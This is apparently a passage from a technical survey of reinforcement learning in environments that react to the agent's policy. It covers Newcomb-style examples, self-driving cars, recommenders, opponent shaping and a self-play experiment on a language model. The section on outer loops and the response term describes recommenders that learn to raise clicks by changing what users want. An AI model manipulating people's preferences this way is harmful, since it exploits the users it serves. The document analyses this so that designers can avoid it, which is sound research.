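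Using a wrong formula can be worse than using none, as happened to the player who trusted a predictor whose forecasts were really coin tosses.

The agent might instead learn the formula from data. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* does something similar for a designer who can adjust the environment as well as the policy. The algorithm trains an action-value function that takes the environment's settings as an extra input, then uses the function's slope with respect to those settings to improve them. In a simulated drone network, its average cost came within about 0.56% of that achieved by a method with full knowledge of the model. The environment in that paper doesn't react to the policy, but the function could take the deployed policy as its extra input instead, like the Q(s, a, π) of Bai and colleagues.

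### Results in the gridworld

Basu and colleagues tested PePG in Mandal and colleagues' gridworld, on an 8 × 8 map with γ = 0.9 and one follower, which responds immediately to each new policy. They compared it with two retraining methods, one from Mandal and colleagues and one from Rank and colleagues. One version of PePG adds an entropy regulariser, a bonus for acting randomly. Each method ran for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds, collecting 100 runs per iteration.

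| Method | Final return | Change in visit counts per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| PePG | about 18 | about 10⁻² |
| PePG with entropy regulariser | about 11 | about 10⁻² |
| Delayed retraining (Rank and colleagues) | about 5 | mostly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² |
| Repeated retraining (Mandal and colleagues) | near 0 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last column fits the theory. Repeated retraining aims for a stable policy, and its policy has almost stopped changing by the end. PePG earns more reward, and its policy is still changing.

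The returns are harder to interpret. The listed rewards are all penalties, totalling at most 0.55 per step even when the penalty for intervening is included. With γ = 0.9, returns should therefore lie between −5.5 and 0, so a return of 18 must include some other reward. This may be the assumed reward ξ θ(s, a), which an agent can raise without steering any better, but Basu and colleagues' description of the experiment isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

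The four methods do not include REINFORCE. Running it with the same learning rate and number of samples would show how much of PePG's lead comes from the response term and how much from taking gradient steps instead of retraining. The formula for the response term may also fit this gridworld poorly, because the follower plans its moves on its own copy of the map.

On one processor, an iteration of PePG took about 12 seconds, compared with 13 for repeated retraining and 24 for delayed retraining. In a separate test of 100 iterations, a learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest return, about 4, but results varied much more between runs than at 0.1.

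### A guarantee with a large remainder

Under the assumed formulas, Basu and colleagues prove that the best policy PePG visits is within

ε + O(1/(1 − γ))

of the optimum after enough iterations. More iterations shrink ε but not the second part.

That second part, the remainder, is about as large as the returns. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, every return lies between −10 and 10. The constant in the proof makes the remainder about 127 times the largest ψ, where ψ measures how strongly the transitions react. Basu and colleagues take ψ to be of order (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.11, which gives a remainder of about 14. If the best policy earns 10, the theorem guarantees only that PePG will find one that earns at least about −4. If rewards were between 0 and 1, it would guarantee nothing, since the returns of any two policies could differ by at most 10. The guarantee becomes useful when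 the reaction is weak. If the largest ψ is 0.01, for example, the remainder is about 1.3.

For environments that don't follow the assumed formulas, the remainder grows to order C/(1 − γ)², where C is at least 1 and measures how much more often the optimal policy reaches some situation than PePG's policy does. This remainder also shrinks to zero as the reaction does. Basu and colleagues point out that the corresponding bounds for retraining are of order 1/(1 − γ)⁴ or worse. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 10,000, so unless the reaction is extremely weak, all of these bounds are larger than any possible loss.

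The proof also has gaps. It uses ψ(s′)(1 − P(s′ | s, a)) as the slope of the log transition probability. If there are two possible next states and ψ is 1 for both, each has probability 1/2 whatever θ is, so the slope should be zero, but this formula gives 1/2. The proof then drops a term on the ground that it can't be negative, but the term contains the advantage, which is negative for any action worse than average.

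Basu and colleagues suspect that some remainder is unavoidable in reactive environments. In the coordination game against a copy, the full gradient leads to the worse option from some starting points. No proof can rule that out, so some condition is certainly unavoidable. But the remainder isn't needed in every reactive environment, since the full gradient leads all the way to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

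### Estimating the gradient by deploying policies

Chen and Huang need no formula for the reaction. Their method is "zeroth-order", meaning that it uses measured returns and no derivatives. It picks a random direction u, deploys the current policy shifted a small distance δ along u and then the same distance the other way, and compares the two returns. Averaging over N directions gives the estimate

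g = (d / 2Nδ) Σᵢ [ J(π + δuᵢ) − J(π − δuᵢ) ] uᵢ,

where d is the number of states times one less than the number of actions. The entries of u sum to zero in each state, so the shifted probabilities still sum to one.

This is a version of finite differences, so the estimate includes the response term.

The method then takes a Frank-Wolfe step. In each state, it finds the action with the largest entry in g and moves the policy a fraction β of the way towards one that takes that action almost always and gives every other action a small probability Δ. This leaves room for the shifts, as long as δ is smaller than Δ.

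The return J here includes an entropy regulariser, which adds −λ log π(a | s) to the reward at every step. In Newcomb's problem the objective becomes

5 + 5p + λH(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 1/2.

Take λ = 2, β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, and start at p = 0.5. There is only one direction to test, towards one box or away from it. Suppose δ is such that the method deploys p = 0.51 and p = 0.49. The average payoffs are 7.55 and 7.45, and the entropy bonuses are equal. The estimate g is (2.5, −2.5), and the gap between its entries is 5, the full slope. One-boxing has the larger entry, so the target is p = 0.98 and the update gives

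p = 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.98 − 0.5) = 0.548.

After 21 such updates, p passes 0.924, where the regularised return peaks. It then moves back and forth around that value, and a smaller β would keep it closer.

The arithmetic assumes exact returns. A real player would need about 25,000 rounds at each policy to distinguish an average return of 7.55 from one of 7.45 with the same confidence as in the earlier comparison of p = 0.5 and p = 0.6.

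### When a flat gradient guarantees the best policy

A zero gradient can mark a local maximum or even a minimum. Chen and Huang look for conditions under which it always marks the global maximum. Their Theorem 1 says that for any two policies π and π′,

J(π′) ≤ J(π) + (1/D) × (largest gain that the gradient at π promises) − (μ/2) ‖π′ − π‖².

D is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state, and must be above zero. The "largest gain" is the most the agent could gain by changing its policy if J were linear. This property is called gradient dominance. When the largest gain at π is zero and μ is zero or more, no policy π′ can be better than π. If μ is negative, the last term allows for an improvement that grows with the distance from π, so a better policy may exist far away.

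The number μ rises with λ and falls with the speed at which the rewards and transitions react. So the guarantee requires a regulariser strong enough to outweigh the reaction. In Newcomb's problem the theorem's formula requires λ to be at least about 57. (Chen and Huang assume rewards between 0 and 1, so we divide the payoffs by 15 to apply the formula and then scale λ back up.)

| λ | Best regularised p | Average payoff | Stable p | Average payoff |
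|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 9.97 | 0.007 | 5.03 |
| 2 | 0.924 | 9.62 | 0.076 | 5.38 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 8.11 | 0.38 | 6.89 |
| 57 | 0.52 | 7.61 | 0.48 | 7.39 |

The payoffs in the table leave out the entropy bonus. At λ = 57 the theorem applies, but the "optimal" player chooses almost at random and does little better than one who retrains with the same regulariser. Newcomb's problem doesn't need such a large λ, because its return is linear and so has no false peaks. The theorem doesn't account for this, since it depends only on how fast the rewards react.

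The regulariser would interfere with the usual convergence proofs because the slope of the entropy bonus becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. Chen and Huang's Theorem 2 uses this steep slope to show that any policy with a flat gradient must give every action at least some minimum probability. A policy that gave an action almost no probability would gain a lot by using it more, so its gradient couldn't be flat. The search can therefore exclude policies with action probabilities too close to zero, which keeps the gradient bounded, without missing the optimum.

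Chen and Huang prove that if μ is at least zero, the method gets within any chosen ε of the regularised optimum with high probability. The number of policies it must evaluate grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation must be accurate to within about ε². If the agent measures returns by averaging runs, the number of runs per evaluation also grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many runs in total.

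### An experiment outside the theorem

Chen and Huang tested the method on a simulated problem with 5 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5. The reward for an action equals the policy's probability of taking it, so the agent earns more by being predictable. The transitions also depend on the policy. Both their method and retraining start from the uniform policy.

Retraining never leaves the uniform policy. When every action has probability 1/4, every action yields a reward of 1/4, so changing the policy gains nothing, and the entropy bonus favours keeping it uniform. The zeroth-order method improves both the regularised and the unregularised return.

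Chen and Huang report the results as curves, but we can calculate how much a policy could improve on the uniform one. The uniform policy earns 5 without the entropy bonus and 18.9 with it. The best regularised policy takes one action in each state about 92% of the time and scores 20.6 with the bonus. Always taking the same action in each state earns 20 without the bonus.

The full gradient is also zero at the uniform policy, because the four actions are interchangeable there. Since this policy isn't optimal, μ is negative and the guarantee doesn't apply. The method probably left the uniform policy because a Frank-Wolfe step has the same length however small the gradient is. A tiny error in the estimate is enough to put one action ahead, and the policy then moves towards it. The theorem's rule for choosing the final policy would undo this, since it picks the policy where the gain predicted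 from the estimated gradient is smallest. With exact returns, that is the uniform policy the search started from.

A larger λ wouldn't make the guarantee useful. The gradient is zero at the uniform policy for every λ, so if the condition held, the uniform policy would be the optimum. The guarantee would then be for the same policy that retraining reaches, which has a plain return of 5 instead of 20. In this gridworld, μ can't reach zero anyway, because one of the terms that lower it also grows with λ.

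### What each method costs

| | PePG | Zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|
| Must know | how rewards and transitions change with the policy | nothing about the reaction |
| Deployments per update | 1 | 2N |
| Deployments in the experiment | 1,000 | 802,000 |
| Leftover error | of order 1/(1 − γ) | none if μ ≥ 0 |

The zeroth-order experiment used 1,000 directions per update and 401 updates. Its 802,000 evaluations took under two hours because a program calculated each return exactly. If the environment were a population of users who needed a day to get used to each policy, the evaluations would take about 2,200 years, while PePG's 1,000 deployments would take less than three. A smaller N would require fewer evaluations but make the estimates noisier.

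PePG's regulariser is optional, and PePG earned more reward in the gridworld without it. Basu and colleagues' theorem sets λ at about 0.03 if there are four actions, rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, but they used λ = 2 in the experiment because it did best in a short trial. The regulariser pulls PePG's policy towards randomness too, so a regularised agent in Newcomb's problem would still occasionally take both boxes.

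### Reactions with a jump

Both theorems assume that the environment reacts smoothly. If the predictor instead fills the opaque box only if p is at least 0.9, the best policy is p = 0.9. It earns 10.5 on average, because the player can take both boxes a tenth of the time and still find the opaque one full. Just below 0.9, the opaque box is empty and the average drops to 0.5.

PePG can't find this policy. A small change in p doesn't affect the box except at the threshold, where the derivative doesn't exist. The response term is therefore zero at every other p, and PePG follows the ordinary gradient. A player who starts at p = 0.95 takes both boxes more and more often, drops below the threshold and ends up earning 5.

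The zeroth-order method does better if it starts above the threshold. Without the regulariser, it again compares policies 0.01 above and below the current one. At p = 0.95 the box is full for both, and the estimated slope is −5. Near the threshold, the box is empty for the lower policy. At p = 0.9, for instance, the two returns are 10.45 and 0.55, which gives a slope of +495 and pushes p back up. With small enough steps, the player stays close to p = 0.91 and earns about 10.45. But a player who starts at p = 0.5 finds the box empty in both trials and learns to take both boxes, just as with PePG.

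## Drivers, users and opponents who adapt over time

The predictors discussed so far mostly settled their response before the agent acted. People need time to learn how a system behaves, and the system can often observe them adjusting. Ordinary action values are enough if the agent observes the reaction and its objective includes rewards from the rounds in which the reaction occurs. If either condition fails, action values run into the same problem as with the earlier predictors.

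### What a day-by-day trial measures

Bell and colleagues suggest reading Newcomb's problem as a simple model of their self-driving car, in which taking both boxes stands for a careful driving style that lets other drivers cut in at no risk. On any day, careful driving is worth 5 more than assertive driving. Other drivers' respect for the car is worth 10p, where p is the share of days on which the car drives assertively.

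Suppose the company tosses a coin each morning, so p is 0.5. Careful days average 10 and assertive days average 5, so the company deploys careful cars everywhere. They earn 5, while an assertive fleet would have earned 10. A longer trial would make the estimate more precise, but it would still wrongly favor careful cars.

A better trial would assign one style to each city and wait for local drivers to get used to it, but it could still mislead if drivers also hear about cars in other cities. Suppose drivers judge a car half by what they see in their own city and half by the national mix of styles. The effective p is then 0.25 in careful cities and 0.75 in assertive ones, and both kinds of city earn 7.5. The trial would find no difference, although a fleet that used one style everywhere would earn twice as much as a fleet that used the other.

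### Do people exploit cautious cars?

There are many anecdotes about people taking advantage of self-driving cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even without the right of way, because she knows the Waymo will stop. Futurism reports a complaint from the head of Uber's self-driving unit that people bullied its cars even while the cars were filming them.

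*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) searched 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars on real roads for moments when a human driver cut in. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars nearby. The difference was almost the same among cars at similar speeds. However, gaps under 5 metres made up 9% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 14% in front of human-driven cars.

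Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo may be exploiting it, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes smoothly. Either would be a reaction to its policy. But the Waymo also keeps a larger distance from the car ahead, which changes the openings that other drivers get, and Alhuraish and colleagues can't separate this effect from the drivers' intentions. They take the higher speed of cars cutting in front of the Waymo as a sign of exploitation. This interpretation is doubtful, because a car that cuts in faster than the one behind it is pulling away, which makes a short gap safer. The reported median smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.1 metres, also needs checking, because it is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry.

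Experiments allow cleaner comparisons, but their results are mixed. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, had 30 people decide in a simulator whether to overtake with a car coming towards them. In half the trials, participants believed that the experimenter was driving the oncoming car, though the same program always controlled it. They overtook about as often either way. Mohammad and colleagues note that in earlier studies, participants accepted smaller gaps with automated cars when they were told how those cars behave, but showed no difference when they weren't. This is what we would expect if drivers react to a policy they know about rather than to automation itself.

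*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a game that gave people time to learn a self-driving car's policy. Online participants played 20 rounds against the virtual car, which approached a one-lane bridge from the other side. They earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the car always backed off to avoid a collision. Of the 18 participants in that group, 16 forced the car off the bridge or blocked it at least once when it had the right of way, and all 16 did so again.

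For the other group, the car retaliated in the round after being bullied by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds and sounding its horn. It then went back to normal if the participant stopped bullying it. Of the 31 people who bullied this car once, 17 did it again. The horn may explain part of the difference, but survey answers mostly mentioned the lost time. Because this was an online game, participants could be rude without anyone getting hurt.

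Other small studies have mixed results. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) found more jaywalking in front of automated cars in a virtual-reality experiment with 36 people. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022), which also tested 36 people, found that aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to act aggressively towards automated cars. However, in the survey *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, pedestrians said they were more cautious around automated cars in two of three scenarios. People can learn to exploit a cautious car, but nobody has a good estimate of how much they do this in traffic.

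Waymo has since changed its policy. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes a senior product manager who says the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The manager doesn't mention bullying. Whatever the motive, people who can see how a whole fleet is doing are searching over policies.

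### Users who choose with the algorithm in mind

In Bell and colleagues' other example, a user wants to watch a cat video but skips it because they expect the site would then recommend little else. The success of the recommendation therefore depends on what the user believes about the recommender's policy.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether users change their behaviour according to how they think a recommendation algorithm works. They gave 750 people a music player they had built, and varied what participants believed about its algorithm while controlling which songs it played. Participants who heard that it mainly tracked "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who heard that it mainly tracked listening time. Behaviour also changed when participants expected personal recommendations at the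 end, which suggests that they were trying to improve those recommendations and not just to please the experimenters. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they also tried to influence their recommendations on real platforms, some by using separate accounts for different moods.

A record of likes under one algorithm poorly predicts what the same people would like under another. Giving each user one algorithm for several months captures part of how users adapt, because they can learn how their own clicks affect what they see, but it misses what they learn from each other. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who agree to interact with a neglected kind of content so that the system will show it to others. In this model, they can improve recommendations overall if a minority's tastes differ enough from the mainstream.

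A recommendation platform may prefer users who don't adapt. In a simulation from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), the platform gained most when the user kept to a fixed clicking policy and least when the user clicked less and less.

### An opponent who copies the last move

A small game shows when action values can handle a delayed reaction. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

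| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

The opponent always copies the agent's move from the previous round. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in the current round, whatever the opponent does, and raises it by 2 in the next round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if 2γ > 1, that is, if the discount factor γ is above 1/2.

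Adding 1 to each payoff and multiplying by 5 turns this into Newcomb's problem with a predictor who bases the prediction on the player's previous choice. That problem had the same threshold. An identical copy that moves at the same time is a different case, because the agent's move has no later effect on the copy.

Let the state be the opponent's next move, which the agent knows because it remembers its own last move. Suppose a Q-learner with γ = 0.9 starts with a table of zeros. In each sweep it tries both moves in both states and replaces every entry with the payoff plus 0.9 times the best entry for the next state.

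| Sweep | Opponent cooperates: cooperate | Opponent cooperates: defect | Opponent defects: cooperate | Opponent defects: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.52 | 2.72 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| limit | 10 | 9.2 | 8 | 7.2 |

After one sweep, the table holds only the immediate payoffs, so defecting has the higher value. In the second sweep, the learner credits cooperation with the good state it leads to. The value of cooperation is then 0.8 higher, which is 2γ − 1, and remains 0.8 higher in later sweeps. With γ = 0, the values don't change after the first sweep, and the learner always defects.

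If the state includes the opponent's next move, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The next state depends on the action taken, not on the probability of taking it, so there is no response term to omit. The usual guarantees for Q-learning apply, and REINFORCE credits each move with the later payoffs it causes.

### Reactions beyond the horizon

Now suppose the opponent copies the move from n rounds ago. Cooperating is worthwhile only if 2γⁿ is greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, that allows a delay of up to 68 rounds. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 68 rounds last about seven seconds, but a city's drivers may need months to form an opinion of the car.

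The agent also has to remember what the opponent is reacting to. If it treats every possible record of its last 20 moves as a separate state, its table needs about a million states.

Sharing a reputation makes the problem worse. If 1,000 cars contribute equally to what drivers expect, each car gets back a thousandth of the benefit its behaviour creates. In the copying game, that would mean giving up 1 to get back 0.002, which no discount factor can make worthwhile. The company could add up rewards across the fleet, but it would then have to find out which of billions of small decisions changed people's expectations, so comparing whole policies is easier.

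### Regret that counts the reaction

Online learning theory has its own version of the distinction between stable and optimal policies. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that ordinary regret, the shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight, makes little sense if the opponent reacts, because it evaluates that fixed action against the opponent's responses to the actions the player actually took.

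Let rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the payoff in round t after the moves x₁ to xₜ. For a fixed alternative y, ordinary regret is

Σ rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − Σ rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ),

and policy regret is

Σ rₜ(y, …, y) − Σ rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ),

each taken for the y that makes it largest. In policy regret, the opponent also gets to react to y. For 100 rounds against the copying opponent, who cooperates in the first round, the results are:

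| Player | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | 98 |

A player who cooperates in a share x of many rounds has an ordinary regret of about x per round and a policy regret of about 1 − x, so the player can reduce one only by increasing the other. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, which it doesn't in this game.

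Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. For example, an opponent might impose a high loss in every later round if the player's first move was the wrong one of two. A player who chooses that move by tossing a coin has an even chance of getting it wrong, and nothing it learns afterwards will help. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because its later moves don't affect its losses.

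A player can handle an opponent that remembers only the last m rounds by repeating each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and giving the learning algorithm only the batch's average payoff. In the copying game with batches of ten, a batch of cooperation averages 1 if the previous batch was also cooperation, and 0.8 if it was defection. A batch of defection averages 0.2 and 0 in the same two cases, so even a learner with γ = 0 and no memory will cooperate. Batches of two are too short, because the gain from defecting in the first round exactly cancels the loss in the second.

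Batching slows learning. If an algorithm's ordinary regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the policy regret of its batched version grows as the two-thirds power of that number. Over a million rounds, these regrets would be on the order of 1,000 and 10,000. As with the finite-difference method, the player has to wait for the environment to adapt before measuring anything.

### Shaping an opponent who learns

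The copying opponent follows a fixed rule, but many opponents learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster et al., 2017) introduced a gradient method for opponent shaping, which means influencing what such an opponent learns.

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the two players' returns when their policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner increases V₁ with θ₂ held fixed. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, a LOLA agent instead looks at its return after the opponent has taken one learning step,

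V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₂ is the slope with respect to θ₂ and η is the opponent's learning rate. The opponent's step depends on θ₁, so the agent differentiates through it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) writes out the resulting update, whose direction is

∇₁V₁ + η [∇₂V₁]ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The added term multiplies the effect of θ₁ on the opponent's learning step by the effect of that step on the agent's return. It is a response term for a reaction that passes through the opponent's learning. (A full derivative would contain one more piece, because the agent's own slope changes once the opponent has moved. The update leaves it out.)

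To see the term at work, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability y in every round. The agent never cooperates after a defection, and cooperates with probability k after the opponent has cooperated. The average payoffs per round are

V₁ = 2y − ky and V₂ = 2ky − y.

The ordinary slope of V₁ with respect to k is −y, so an ordinary learner stops returning favours. The opponent's learning step is η(2k − 1), which increases with k at the rate 2η. V₁ increases with the opponent's cooperation at the rate 2 − k, so the extra term is 2η(2 − k). At k = y = 0.5, the extra term is 3η and the ordinary slope is −0.5, so the agent becomes more willing to return favours if η is above 1/6. If η is below 1/6, the agent becomes less willing to return them, even though it looks one step ahead.

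In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary gradient learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. In repeated matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, LOLA agents settled on playing heads and tails with equal probability, while ordinary learners failed to converge.

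*COLA* (2022) objects that LOLA assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each tries to shape the other without expecting to be shaped, and together they can move away from a stable outcome that ordinary learning would keep. COLA's method looks for updates that are consistent with each other. According to *LOQA* (2024), an earlier variant called stable opponent shaping mixes LOLA with a more cautious method that has strong convergence guarantees. LOQA replaces the assumed gradient learner with an opponent who learns action values.

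A shaping agent can teach its opponent to cooperate and still take most of the reward. In the example above, the opponent learns to cooperate as long as k is above 1/2. At k = 1, each player ends up with 1 per round. An agent that looked ahead to the end of the opponent's learning would choose k = 0.51 and earn 1.49, leaving the opponent with 0.02.

### When an outer loop finds the reaction

An agent can also exploit reactions that its designer meant it to ignore. The prisoner's dilemma in Krueger and colleagues' experiment is the copying game with γ = 0 and the opponent's move hidden. They also halve the payoffs and subtract 1/2, which doesn't affect the best choice. The inner learner was REINFORCE with a single parameter, which set its probability of defecting. On its own, it almost always learned to defect.

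The outer loop of population-based training led to more cooperation when the population was larger, up to 1,000 learners, and when it compared learners more often. Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every round, so the longer period over which it measures rewards can't be the whole explanation.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation between cooperating and earning more, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and is benefiting from that. With these payoffs, five cooperators earn 0 each. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 in its first round as a defector, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. From its second round on, a defector earns −1/2, which is less than the cooperators get. If the inner learners change nothing, all five are cooperating again by the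 sixth round.

Two further tests distinguished between the explanations. When the outer loop was REINFORCE, which adds up rewards over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. An ε-greedy Q-learner with no outer loop kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only if its initial estimates and the starting state favoured cooperation. This is the same cycle that kept the history-averaging learner one-boxing in about five rounds out of six.

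A forecasting test with no rewards for actions gave the same result. The learner had to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But if it forecast a value above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. Learners trained the ordinary way did not exploit this, but those trained with the outer loop often did.

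In the recommendation simulation, ten types of users chose among ten types of articles. Seeing a topic at the top of the page always increased a user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The outer loop selected 20 recommenders for accuracy every ten steps. Compared with ordinary training, it increased the shift in users among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate but reduced it among less accurate ones, so a test on weak recommenders could have missed the effect.

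### The case for leaving the response term out

Krueger and colleagues don't object to influence as such. A collision-warning system, for example, is meant to change drivers' behaviour and so make its own predictions false. The problem arises when the reward doesn't specify which means are acceptable. A recommender rewarded for accuracy can earn the same reward by learning what people like or by making them easier to predict.

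A small example shows how the response term pushes a recommender towards changing people. Suppose it shows sensational articles with probability x and serious ones otherwise. Users click on serious articles half the time. They click on sensational ones with probability 0.3 + 0.4x, because exposure gives them a taste for these. The average click rate is

J = 0.5 − 0.2x + 0.4x².

At x = 0.3 the ordinary slope is −0.08, and a learner that follows it ends up showing only serious articles, with a click rate of 50%. Adding the response term of +0.12 makes the full slope +0.04. A learner that follows the full slope ends up showing only sensational articles, with a click rate of 70%. This is the best policy as measured by click rate, but the learner reaches it by changing what users want.

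Penalising manipulation instead would require the designer to describe every form of it in advance. A learner that gets no credit for changing people has no incentive to look for ways to manipulate them, or to prevent them from changing. Krueger and colleagues think this is often better than rewarding a system for keeping preferences as they are, since good arguments also change people's minds.

The bridge experiment raises a similar issue for cars. Cooper and colleagues calculated that if human drivers responded in their own interest, the car would earn the most by always crossing the bridge first, even when the other driver had the right of way. They instead had the car respect the right of way unless the driver had crossed out of turn in the previous round. A car company that simply maximised deployed return could end up with a fleet that ignores the right of way.

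Leaving the term out gives people only limited protection. In the recommender example, the two learners reach different policies only if x starts between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, users already click more on sensational articles, and the ordinary learner also shows them only those. The harm then comes from following tastes that the system has already changed, which requires no foresight. Omitting the term also worsens performance where influence is harmless or useful, as with a careful car that nobody lets through.

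A designer can treat different reactions differently, though. The response term is a sum of contributions, and an algorithm that calculates it from a model, as PePG does, could include the effect of the car teaching drivers to respect its right of way and leave out changes in what users want, provided the model separates the two. Methods that measure the deployed return directly can't make this distinction, because they measure only the total.

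That includes the people who run the system. If a company trains several recommenders without the response term, tries each on its users for a few months and keeps the one that gets the most clicks, it has added the outer loop manually.

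## A language model trained against copies of itself

In the copying game, cooperation was rewarded one round later, but there is no such reward when the opponent is a copy that moves at the same time. This harder case is easy to set up with language models, because a training program can draw several answers from one model and play them against each other. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) describes such an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The training taught the model to defect and also changed its answers to abstract questions about decision theory.

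The payoffs are those of the copying game: 1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and otherwise −1 for the cooperator and 2 for the defector. The copies have the same weights and read the same prompt, so they cooperate with the same probability p, but they draw their answers independently. The average payoff is

J = p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p.

If the copy's behaviour stays fixed, cooperating is worth 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 2p, so the ordinary slope is −1 at every p. A copy that cooperates gives the agent 2 more than a copy that defects, whatever the agent does, so the response term is +2 and the full slope is +1. These are the numbers from Newcomb's problem divided by 5.

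An updateless agent would always cooperate here. As in Newcomb's problem, what evidential decision theory recommends depends on how uncertain the model is about its own p. Suppose it considers every p from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, its estimate of p rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if it defects, the estimate falls to 1/3. The difference is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, which is less than the 1 it gives up by cooperating, so the theory recommends defecting. The theory recommends cooperating if the model is fairly sure that p is close to 0 or close to 1 but doesn't know which.

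### Grading within a group

The researchers used a variant of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them. Each group had 16 answers. An answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15, and the update reinforced the answer by its score minus the group's mean.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and scores (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores 24/15 = 1.6. The group's mean score is 0.75, so the update makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. With these payoffs, defectors score 17/15 more than cooperators in any group that contains both choices. If all 16 answers make the same choice, every score equals the mean and the update changes nothing.

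The group's mean always equals its share of cooperators, here 12/16, or 0.75. If only four of the 16 answers cooperate later in training, the mean drops to 0.25. This drop doesn't affect the update, which only compares answers within a group.

Subtracting the mean isn't what causes the problem, though. Like the baseline in REINFORCE, it only makes the updates less noisy.

Each update improves the model against the copies it has just played. Against a copy that cooperates 75% of the time, a model that always defects earns 1.5 on average, while one that also cooperates 75% of the time earns 0.75. But the next group comes from the updated model, which cooperates less. The process ends at p = 0, where the average payoff is 0, the lowest that any policy can earn in this game.

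In the comments, one reader argued that an algorithm whose reward falls during training must be badly broken. Others replied that Bell and colleagues' theory predicts this result, and that nobody has worked out a standard alternative for such games. The researchers compared the fall to a chess program that trains against itself and wins less often because its opponent is improving too. The comparison is only partly apt, because chess is zero-sum, whereas here both copies end up worse off.

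### The training run

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, choosing ones on which the untrained model cooperated at different rates. At every step they drew 16 answers to each prompt, or 512 answers per step. They trained a rank-32 adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. The model's behaviour converged after 70 steps.

The prompts present the game in many forms. In one, two stallholders each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, two fishing crews share a lake and can limit their catch or take everything. Some prompts don't look like a dilemma, such as a request for a haiku, where mentioning a river counts as cooperating. None of the prompts contains words like "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

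Kimi's reasoning changes across the published answers to the market-stall prompt. At steps 1 and 35, it goes through the argument for slashing prices but holds its price because it concludes that an identical copy will make the same choice. At step 70, it argues that slashing pays more whatever the other stall does. It still notes that the other vendor is a copy, but now concludes that both will see that slashing pays more and do it.

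Half of the prompts pay 10 instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator, which changes the best policy. The average payoff is then

J = 9p − 8p²,

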